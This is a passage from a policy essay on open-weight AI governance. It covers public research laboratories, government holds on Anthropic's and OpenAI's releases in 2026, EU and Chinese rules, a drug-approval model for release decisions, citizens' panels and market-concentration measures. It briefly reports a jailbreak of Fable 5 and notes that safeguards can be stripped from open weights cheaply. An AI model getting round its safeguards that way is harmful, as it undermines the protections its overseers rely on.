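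The laboratory needs a publication rule that it can keep following as its models improve. Chatham House recounts that the French company Mistral launched as an open-source laboratory in mid-2023 but had kept its newest model closed by early 2024. A non-profit would face less commercial pressure, but its safety reasons for secrecy would grow stronger as its models improved. The BLOOM, OLMo, Marin and Apertus projects can publish nearly everything partly because stronger models are already available, but a public laboratory could safely release less as it approached the frontier.

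Founders should therefore decide in advance what the laboratory will publish immediately, what it will delay and what would justify withholding something for longer. The AI Now Institute wants governments to make open licences and public governance conditions of their funding. An open licence is a sensible condition for safety research and for models well below the frontier. But requiring one for every model could oblige the laboratory to publish a model it had just found to be dangerous.

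Stasenko also wants a licence that requires modified versions of a model to stay open, as some software licences do. She calls a company's open weights a gift that it can revoke, which is true only in the sense that the company can keep its future models to itself. It can't take back copies people already have. Her licence would need an exception for dangerous modifications, or it could require someone to publish a version that had become good at designing toxins.

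The laboratory could also spread knowledge by training officials. After a year helping with a training run, a civil servant might be able to tell when a company's claim is implausible. She could use that skill back at her ministry without taking any secret settings or working attacks with her. A laboratory that trained 30 officials a year would soon give a government more independent expertise than published papers could, provided that most of them stayed in public service.

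### Security and pay

The laboratory's private weights would attract thieves, and universities are used to open buildings and visiting scholars. The safest arrangement is to keep the weights at one site and let researchers elsewhere send experiments there, because the risk of theft grows with each site that holds a copy. If each site has a 2% chance of losing its weights in any year, one site has about a 10% chance of a theft over five years. If five sites hold the same model and their risks are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one of them over the same period is about 40%.

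Strict security also creates problems for an institution whose purpose is to share. Background checks take time and can exclude foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the field. A laboratory could have most staff work in ordinary offices on models that anyone may see, while a small group works in a secure building. The larger group would then need a reliable way to learn what the smaller one had discovered.

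Pay may be a harder problem than security. Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, reports that companies paid two or three times as much as universities a decade ago and now pay more than ten times as much. Paying two hundred researchers $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, as much as Konwinski's entire pledge. Companies could still outbid the laboratory for the people it most wanted.

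The loss of academics to AI companies is already affecting open research. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, citing The Information, reports that in 2026 Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on academic leave. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed Marin 32B. Gonzalez told The Information that academics used to bring what they learned in industry back to their students, but he expects most of his colleagues now on leave to stay with the companies.

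Money is only part of the reason. Gonzalez said that anyone with industry's research resources would find it very hard to return to a university where students have little equipment. A public laboratory's contracts could therefore guarantee a set amount of chip time, several years of job security and the right to publish under the agreed rule. Some people would accept lower pay on those terms. In October, Bengio (2026) appealed to researchers in the companies to leave, in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*. More of them might leave if they could continue serious research elsewhere.

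### Adding another competitor

The main objection to a public-interest frontier laboratory is that it would speed up the race and give spies another target. OpenAI's history supports the concern about the race. Its founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and its 2018 charter promised that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. It has since become one of the fastest competitors. A public laboratory would also be under pressure to hurry, because politicians who had spent billions on it would want it to beat a rival.

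Konwinski replies that the goal is "not to recreate the frontier labs". The commons could instead work below the frontier on safety, evaluation and cheaper methods. This is convincing for safety research, where such work has already produced useful results. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, reported substantial findings about filtering dangerous knowledge from models with only 6.9 billion weights. Thieves would also have little reason to steal a laboratory's weights if its best model were no stronger than what anyone can download, although the laboratory would still have to protect confidential test results and any secrets that companies shared with it.

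Work on evaluation has more mixed effects. Konwinski hopes that open researchers can design the benchmarks that determine what companies try to improve. Laude has already funded a team whose benchmark Dario Amodei mentioned at the launch of Claude 4, so a small grant can influence a large company. But a better test of ability also gives companies a better target, which may help them make more capable models faster. To avoid this, a public laboratory could concentrate on testing safeguards, testing for deception and checking companies' claims.

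The reply fails for methods that make training cheaper. A technique that halves the cost of training helps universities, but a company with a hundred thousand chips can use it too, probably to train a stronger model. The new architectures that Konwinski hopes scarcity will produce could have the same effect. The laboratory's cost-cutting methods would therefore need the same review before publication as a company's, even if the laboratory developed them using only small models.

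A laboratory working below the frontier would also give up some of what Asawa and Gonzalez want, a group of independent people who have trained the most capable systems themselves. Access to companies' unreleased models could partly make up for this. Researchers could study how those models behave, but they would learn less about the decisions and failures that produced them.

A sensible founder would start with safety and evaluation research on smaller models, since they cost less and add little to the race. Before opening, the laboratory could state what would justify training a larger model, such as a promising safeguard that nobody could test on smaller models and that no company would let outsiders test on its systems. If the laboratory trained a larger model, it would have to decide whether to release it, and its staff would want their years of work published.

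## Deciding who approves a release and how stakeholders choose

Researchers who want to publish their work, and companies that expect to profit from it, are badly placed to judge alone whether publishing it is safe. Someone has to approve or refuse each release, and someone has to design the overall system, including whether developers normally publish weights, who studies unreleased models and what the public pays for. In medicine, legislators decided that new drugs need approval, and a separate regulator decides whether a particular drug gets it.

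Approving a release and choosing a design call for different people. Whoever approves a release needs technical knowledge and has to act within weeks. The choice of design depends largely on how much a society values cheap access, independent research or a vote, which expertise in machine learning does not settle.

### Leaving approval to the developer

In most countries, the developer decides whether to release a model. It knows the model best, and it can delay a release without waiting for a law, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It can also ignore its own precautions. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

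In September 2026 six American companies accepted a mild check on this freedom. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary agreement in which they promised internal controls, risk reviews and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

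An auditor could embarrass a company that ignored its own controls. But the company hires the auditor and still decides whether to release. The accord also binds only SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out every Chinese developer of open-weight models.

### The holds of June 2026

A government can overrule a developer. Within two weeks in June 2026, the US government forced one model off the market and delayed another. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

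Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It described the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This account comes from a company that had just lost its best product, and the government had given it only verbal evidence, so nobody outside could check either side.

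The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the directive.

By then the government had also intervened with OpenAI. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would first offer its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) cites a report that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then examined the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

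When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That may be legally true, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it had just seen a rival lose its main product overnight. In practice, the government could stop a release without publishing a standard, meeting a deadline or hearing an appeal.

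Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime and thinks it is good that the government acted at all, even without defined standards. OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but did not want it to become the default. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases and wants a law that makes the process transparent and fair. Hashim's view is persuasive if the models were dangerous enough, but the government published no evidence by which to judge that. The hold on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had drawbacks for security. Hashim notes reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), whose analysts had been testing Mythos, lost access to it.

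Both holds worked only because the companies had kept the weights private.

### The federal testing framework

The administration was meanwhile building a more regular process. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design it, including a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it, and can choose those partners with officials. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

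Agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). By then a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the administration had largely left developers of open models out of the preview it gave to others. This makes it harder for a university laboratory to prepare for the rules than for a large company that has read them.

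The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train on them, but no good reason to hide the threshold, the procedure or the grounds for appeal.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers, so they are more independent than an auditor hired by a company. But they depend on government contracts, so they would be a weaker check on officials who wanted a particular answer. The federation also wants published criteria for choosing the partners who get early access.

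The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models. Developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short. The criteria cover only hacking, so they would miss a model that was poor at hacking but helped people make biological weapons.

Officials have also decided not to test some of the models that governments find hardest to control. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports, citing unnamed sources, that officials told leading American companies on 4 August that the framework would not apply to Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese company can therefore publish a model's weights without American review, while an American company waits up to 30 days for the government to examine a closed model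 of similar ability. The rules are unpublished, so American developers of open-weight models cannot tell how the government would treat theirs.

There is a practical case for the exemption. The United States cannot make a Chinese company submit a model before publication, and inviting one to do so would probably achieve little. But once anyone can download a model, CAISI can test it without the company's cooperation, as it has already done with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It could do the same with every strong foreign release and tell defenders within days what the model can do. This would give hospitals and software maintainers an idea of which repairs were urgent.

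Despite the secrecy, CAISI already has access and experience that help prepare it for such work. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has agreements with five developers and has run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies also give it versions with weaker safeguards. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the earliest of these agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

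### Open models in European and Chinese rules

The European Union regulates AI developers without requiring them to get permission before releasing a model. Under its AI Act of 2024, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer of an open model is exempt from most of the documentation duties if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets everyone use, change and share the model. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

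This exemption does not apply to models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. The Swiss model Apertus is below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above it, since it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the weights are public.

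Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model. Withdrawal would work for a model behind an API, but an order to withdraw open weights could remove them only from the developer's download page and perhaps from European hosting sites, not from private machines. The Commission therefore needs to act before publication, but the Act doesn't require it to approve or refuse anything at that stage. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act addresses this by encouraging safeguards and clear documentation before release.

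The size of a training run is also an imperfect guide to danger, as Z.ai's further training of GLM-5.3 showed. The Commission's guidance generally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A person who strips out safeguards for $100 would use far less than that, although criminal law might still apply.

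China's binding 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* finds that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is guidance, not a licensing law. Tse and colleagues summarise the advice on open models from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which wants developers and open-source communities to work more closely together, disclose risks, define prohibited uses clearly and settle who is responsible for security. This advice could help careful developers, but it gives nobody the power to stop developers who ignore it.

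Licence restrictions on use are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it.

### An independent body on the model of drug approval

Drug approval offers a way to separate the decision from both the company and the politicians of the day. A company pays for trials of a new drug and gives the results to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA scientists examine the data and aim to reach a standard decision in about ten months, often with public advice from panels of outside experts. Asawa and Gonzalez also draw the comparison with medicine, which they call "imperfect but useful".

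The comparison with drug approval is most useful for procedure. An applicant for drug approval knows what evidence it must provide, when to expect an answer and how to challenge a refusal, none of which Anthropic knew in June. Regulators also approve a drug for a stated use, and an AI regulator could approve one form of release at a time. Vetted defenders could then use a model through an API months before the public, and the developer would need separate approval to publish the model's weights.

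Drug approval is a less useful guide to the science of evaluating a model. A drug trial can compare patients who took a fixed dose with patients who did not, but no comparable trial covers everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do or fine-tune it to do. The harm from a misused model also falls mainly on people other than the user, unlike the harm from a bad drug, which falls mainly on the people who take it.

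Reviews could also take too long. If open models follow closed ones by about six months, a ten-month review would often end after a comparable open model had appeared elsewhere. A 30-day review would be more useful, but the regulator might not finish in time, so the law has to state what happens if it misses the deadline.

A release should go ahead without the regulator's decision only if it can be reversed. Suppose the developer of Heron, a hypothetical model that is good at hacking, applies both to sell access through an API and to publish the weights. If the regulator has found no serious problem after 30 days, the company could start selling access, because it could still close the service if testers found one later. It would have to keep the weights private until the regulator approved their release. This rule would let a slow regulator delay open models more than closed ones, so the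 law should limit it to models above a published level of ability and let developers ask a court to order a decision.

As well as independence, an AI regulator's experts would need a binding vote, or at least a rule that anyone who overruled them must publish the reasons. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its outside advisers had voted overwhelmingly that the evidence did not show it worked, and three of the advisers resigned.

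Even a well-designed regulator would have authority in only one country. Its approval would matter to foreign developers only if other governments recognised its tests, or if those developers wanted to sell to customers it could protect. Still, an independent body is the best of the three options for models near the frontier, because neither a developer nor a government in a hurry has much reason to publish evidence against its own decision. The developer can decide alone for a model far below the frontier, because requiring a small university laboratory to get approval for every model would concentrate power again.

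### What consultations have changed so far

An independent regulator can apply rules about openness, but it has no special right to choose them. Asawa and Gonzalez want the design to come from frontier laboratories, academics, policymakers, funders, civil society and companies that build on AI. Most of these are organisations with expertise or a financial stake. The list includes the public only through "civil society", and it might leave out people in countries without an AI industry.

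Several recent exercises have tried to bring more people in.

| Exercise | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model; Anthropic later adopted one principle |
| US consultation on open weights, 2024 | 332 written comments | A report advising the government to monitor open models and not yet restrict them |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot | Recommendations to Belgian politicians |
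| Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, 2024 | More than 45 experts and practitioners | A research agenda for the French AI summit of 2025 |
| Concordia AI's workshops, 2026 | Participants at events in Paris and Shanghai | Suggestions for the voluntary framework it wrote with Z.ai |

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes how twelve people spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper for the Columbia Convening before a larger group met in San Francisco. The participants identified missing safety tools and proposed five research directions, including better content filters and safeguards for AI agents. The organisers say the results informed relevant parts of the summit. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the summit's declaration, which had 64 signatories, endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the particular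 problems of advanced models.

The organisers had largely decided in favour of openness before anyone arrived. The series began in 2023 with an open letter calling openness "an antidote not a poison", which more than 1,800 people signed. The 20 authors listed at the head of the paper include employees of Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Google DeepMind, all of which publish or host open models. Invited insiders can produce a good list of missing tools, but they cannot claim to have chosen openness for everyone else. The same applies to the Open Frontier meeting that Konwinski's institute convened.

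Concordia AI co-hosted two workshops for the framework by Tse and colleagues, one at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris and another with the research organisation FAR.AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The acknowledgements include thanks to the participants but not their names or number, and readers cannot tell what the workshops changed. All eight contributors to the text work for Concordia AI or Z.ai, so the people who decided which suggestions to accept included employees of a company that the framework is meant to guide.

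The American consultation was open to anyone who could write a comment. President Biden ordered it in 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, ran it. In July 2024 the agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out a future need for restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. President Trump rescinded the original order in January 2025, which ended the mandate for this work. A written consultation also favours those who employ people to write submissions, and counting comments does not show what the wider public thinks.

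For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of Americans, not chosen for their expertise, which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on them showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later adopted a principle on disability rights from the exercise for Claude 3.

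The consultation affected the product more than most consultations do. But Anthropic chose the question, built the model, measured the results and decided which principle to keep. It did not ask whether it should release Claude or publish Claude's weights, and people outside the United States did not take part.

Organisers in Belgium chose the members of a citizens' panel by lot. The panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024, during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union, to hear from experts and write recommendations. But European negotiators had already agreed the text of the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament passed it in March, before the panel had finished. Belgian politicians could still read the panel's advice, but it came too late to affect the most important law on the subject.

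Citizens' assemblies can have more influence when a government plans what will happen to their advice. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposal, and voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum. The subject was different, and public opinion may already have been moving that way, but unlike the Belgian panel, the Irish assembly had a route to a decision.

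### A procedure that answers these failures

Suppose a parliament has to choose how its country will spread power over AI. It could organise the choice in seven steps:

1. **Mandate.** Parliament passes a short law that sets the question and gives a panel six months to answer it. The government must adopt the result or explain to parliament within 60 days why it will not.
2. **Selection.** The national statistics office draws 100 members by lot to match the population's age, income, education and region, and pays them for their time. Companies and campaigners can give evidence but cannot vote.
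3. **Shared evidence.** A secretariat with legal power to demand test results compiles one file for everybody. Developers can add comments to it but cannot remove anything.
4. **Options.** Members can change the proposals or add another before they vote.
5. **Decision rule.** They agree on a minimum safety requirement, the importance of each aim and a voting method before they see any scores.
6. **Published reasons.** The panel explains its choice and prints the minority's objections beside it.
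7. **Review date.** The panel's successors reconsider the choice after 18 months, or sooner if a new model changes the risks.

Sharing evidence is the hardest step, because developers will call some results trade secrets and the government will classify others. The secretariat could let three or four independent testers read the protected material and tell the panel, in public, whether it supports what the developers and officials claim. Panel members would have to trust those testers, but they would no longer depend entirely on the company that wanted to publish the model or the agency that wanted to block its publication.

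A national panel also leaves out foreigners who will live with its decision. If the country publishes a model's weights, people in Malawi can use the model, and criminals can use it against them. If it withholds the weights, Malawian developers may have to buy access from an American or Chinese company. The parliament could pay for parallel panels in several poorer countries, run by local organisers and given the same evidence, and require its own government to respond to their conclusions. It could not give them a vote under its constitution, so this would solve only part of the problem.

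Panel members drawn by lot would not need to understand frontier models well enough to judge a fine-tuning test. Experts would tell them which models each possible safety requirement would block and what benefits people would lose as a result, and the members would decide how much risk to accept to keep those benefits. The panel would choose only the design within which the regulator works. The regulator would approve individual models, because six months is too long to spend on each one.

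### A choice among three designs

Suppose the panel is considering three designs for models as capable as Heron. With open weights, developers would publish their models for anyone to download. A shared laboratory would give vetted researchers chips, data and access to private weights. A public service would host a model for all residents under rules set by an elected board. The example leaves out profit for brevity, so the panel scores each design from 0 to 10 on how widely it spreads the other three kinds of power.

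| Design | Use | Building | Say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Shared laboratory | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Public service | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Open weights score low on giving people a say because those who own a copy had no part in deciding to publish the weights. The public service scores low on letting people build because residents can use the model but cannot alter it.

The panel multiplies each score by the weight it gives to that aim and adds the results. If use counts for 60% and the other aims for 20% each, open weights get 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.2. Different weightings produce different winners:

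| Weighting | Open weights | Shared laboratory | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Use 60%, others 20% each | **7.2** | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Building 60%, others 20% each | 6.4 | **7.2** | 4.4 |
| Say 60%, others 20% each | 4.4 | 6.0 | **7.2** |

The members could agree on every score and still disagree about the best design if they weighted the criteria differently. A company or ministry that chose the weights would therefore choose the winner, while appearing only to do arithmetic. Changing a single score can also change the winner. With the weighting that favours use, raising the public service's score for use from 7 to 9 would put it ahead of open weights, by 7.6 to 7.2. The panel should publish such checks, because readers should have less confidence in a result that depends on one doubtful score.

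Voting does not remove the problem. Suppose 40 panel members care most about use, 35 about building and 25 about having a say, and each ranks the designs by the corresponding row of the table. In head-to-head votes, the panel would choose open weights over the public service by 75 to 25, the public service over the shared laboratory by 65 to 35, and the shared laboratory over open weights by 60 to 40. Every design loses to one of the others. If the chair holds a vote between two designs and then one between the winner and the third, the third always wins. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it is the reason to fix the voting method in advance.

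The scores so far don't account for danger. If the panel added safety as a fourth aim, a design could still make up for poor safety with high scores on the other three. Suppose safety counts for a tenth of the total, the weighting that favours use applies to the rest, and open weights score 1 for safety while the public service scores 7. Open weights would still win, by about 6.6 to 6.5.

A minimum requirement prevents this. The panel could rule out any design that publishes weights that an attacker with a million dollars could turn into substantial help for hackers. Heron fails that test once someone removes its safeguards, so the panel would reject open weights before adding up any scores. The option would stay excluded even if use counted for 100% of the score. Both remaining designs keep the weights private, though the panel would have to check that their security could prevent theft.

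The requirement would also end the circular vote in this example, since the public service beats the shared laboratory by 65 to 35. But it gives a great deal of power to whoever writes and applies it. Requiring that a design have no possible harm would eliminate all three, while a requirement based only on recorded harm might eliminate none. The panel should therefore set the limit itself, after hearing what each version would block, and leave the testing to people who work for neither the developers nor the ministry.

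The ruling would apply only to Heron and models like it. A weaker model could pass the same test, and the country could publish its weights while offering Heron through the public service. The reason for excluding open weights would be weaker if defenders later repaired most of the flaws that Heron can exploit, or if a foreign company published an equally capable model. The panel's successors would then have to consider all three designs again.

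## Checking whether power has spread and safety has held

When the panel's successors meet after 18 months, they will need to know who gained power under the chosen design and whether the releases did any harm. The panel should choose the measures and record their starting values before anyone publishes a model. Otherwise a company or ministry could later pick whichever figures happened to improve.

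### A measure for each kind of power

| Power | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Downloads, and the share of AI work that people do with open models | Whether anyone runs the downloaded files; use on private machines |
| Building | Independent groups that have trained a model near the frontier in the past year | Groups that could do so but have not; hidden dependence on another developer |
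| Profit | Each company's share of revenue | Money that users save by paying less |
| Say | Binding decisions in which outsiders took part | How much each decision mattered, and who chose the outsiders |

Downloads are the easiest of these to count and the least informative. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads from Hugging Face and Meta's Llama models had 476 million, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). A company's servers may download the same file every time they restart, so these totals do not show that Qwen had twice as many users as Llama.

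To count builders, the panel has to define "near the frontier" and "independent". It might count a group as near the frontier if its best model is less than six months behind the leader. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 among the strongest open models and ranks those of the French company Mistral lower. Independence is harder to establish. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that if the claims of distillation are true, developers of open models are relying on work that closed companies paid for. He also thinks outsiders may never learn how much state support the Chinese laboratories receive. A reviewer could ask whether each group could still train its next model if any one company or government stopped helping it.

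Few decisions would count towards the public's say. Anthropic adopted a principle from its public consultation, but that would not count because it was free to ignore the result. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI let in during 2026 would not count either, because their published terms cover what they can see and publish, not whether a model is released. A more useful measure than a count would be the fraction of frontier models released in a year that an independent body could have stopped.

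### How Mozilla measured use and revenue

In July 2026 Mozilla said that open models account for "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but only 4% of the revenue. The first figure, and probably the second, comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models run by different companies.

The third is a share of the tokens OpenRouter handled in late 2025. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) notes that this leaves out services that companies run themselves, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The share also leaves out open models that people run on their own machines.

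The 4% matches a finding in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which Mozilla cites. Nagle and Yue had no company's accounts, so they estimated revenue by multiplying OpenRouter's daily token counts for each model from May to September 2025 by the lowest price any host charged. Open models had 20.67% of the tokens and 4.18% of the estimated revenue.

Mozilla's headline therefore seems to combine a share of use from late 2025 with a share of revenue from earlier months, when open models had only a fifth of the use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* quotes Mozilla's report as giving 20% of use and 4% of revenue, which are consistent with each other. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models cost about 16% as much per token as closed ones, so a third of the tokens would have brought in about 7% of the revenue rather than 4%.

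OpenRouter also does not represent the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. They suspect that customers who chose a service that makes switching easy are unusually willing to try open models.

Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because one request to an AI agent can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions. In June 2026 the top five models by tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, but Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that open models did not lead in the number of requests. In August, according to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in requests for 51 weeks.

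Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had passed half by mid-2026, but there is no matching figure for their share of revenue. One hint comes from the private research firm Sacra, where Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's own income per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models.

A small share of revenue is partly good news, since it means users are paying less. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved another $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and did better on tests. They extrapolated from OpenRouter to the whole market and did not account for other reasons to stay with a closed model, such as reliability or a supplier's contractual promises. Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

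The people who train open models may get even less than 4%. Customers pay whichever company runs the model, and that company may owe the developer nothing.

### Measuring concentration

Economists summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

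A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal companies score 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, which here is 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. Squaring makes the largest companies count most, so a dozen tiny newcomers barely change the result.

Suppose five developers of open models enter this market and together take 20% of the use but 4% of the revenue, as in Nagle and Yue's data. The three older companies divide the rest of both in the same proportions as before.

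| | Share of use | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | 48% |
| Company B | 24% | 28.8% |
| Company C | 16% | 19.2% |
| Each of five open developers | 4% | 0.8% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Equivalent number of equal companies | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Use has spread noticeably, but revenue is almost as concentrated as before. A government that looked only at use would greatly overestimate how much the market has changed.

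Nagle and Yue's figures allow a rough calculation for the week of 14 September 2025. OpenRouter's customers spent an estimated $2.7 million that week on Anthropic's models, $831,000 on Google's, $359,000 on OpenAI's and $348,000 on xAI's. They spent $76,000 on models from DeepSeek, the leading open developer. The index for revenue among the ten largest developers was about 0.43, equivalent to 2.3 companies of equal size.

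The result also depends on which market the reviewer measures. If all eight developers in the table rented their chips from two cloud companies, one with 60% of the business and the other with 40%, the index for computing power would be 0.52. That is equivalent to fewer than two companies of equal size, however many developers rent from them.

### The argument that openness entrenches large firms

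Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) focus on this kind of dependence in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*. They accept that open AI can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend existing models. But a model also depends on data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and publishing its weights does not distribute any of these. The large companies still own most of the computing power and the products through which customers reach AI.

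They argue that openness can even strengthen those companies. Meta and Google created the two best-known frameworks for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and gave them away. Developers who learn a company's framework then produce work that the company can easily absorb. A cloud company earns money when customers rent its machines to run a free model. Large firms can also use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

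Some later evidence fits this account. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of opening a model cover less than half of the immediate costs, so its owner must expect a longer-term advantage. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that AMD, Cisco and Cloudflare were among the companies that signed the July letter. All three sell equipment or services for running AI. OpenRouter may soon belong to a larger company too, since the payments firm Stripe agreed in August to buy it.

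The prices are evidence against the strongest version of the argument. In 2025 customers on OpenRouter could get GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, but they could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 competing hosts. Open weights prevent a developer from being the only company that can run its model. Widder and his co-authors are right that this doesn't change who controls computing power, but the developer still loses real power.

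### Whether Chinese open models spread power or move it

Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to more than 45% in April 2026, according to @IT. The American companies that led the field in 2024 therefore lost ground there, which we would not expect if openness mainly entrenched them. News reports sometimes exaggerate what such figures show. Shah (2025), in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, described an earlier share as a part of "total global use", though it came from a study of OpenRouter.

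@IT also gives token counts for the six most used models in June 2026:

| Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 18.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 14.9 |
| Hy3 Preview | Tencent | 14.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 14.3 |
| Owl Alpha | Meituan | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.0 |

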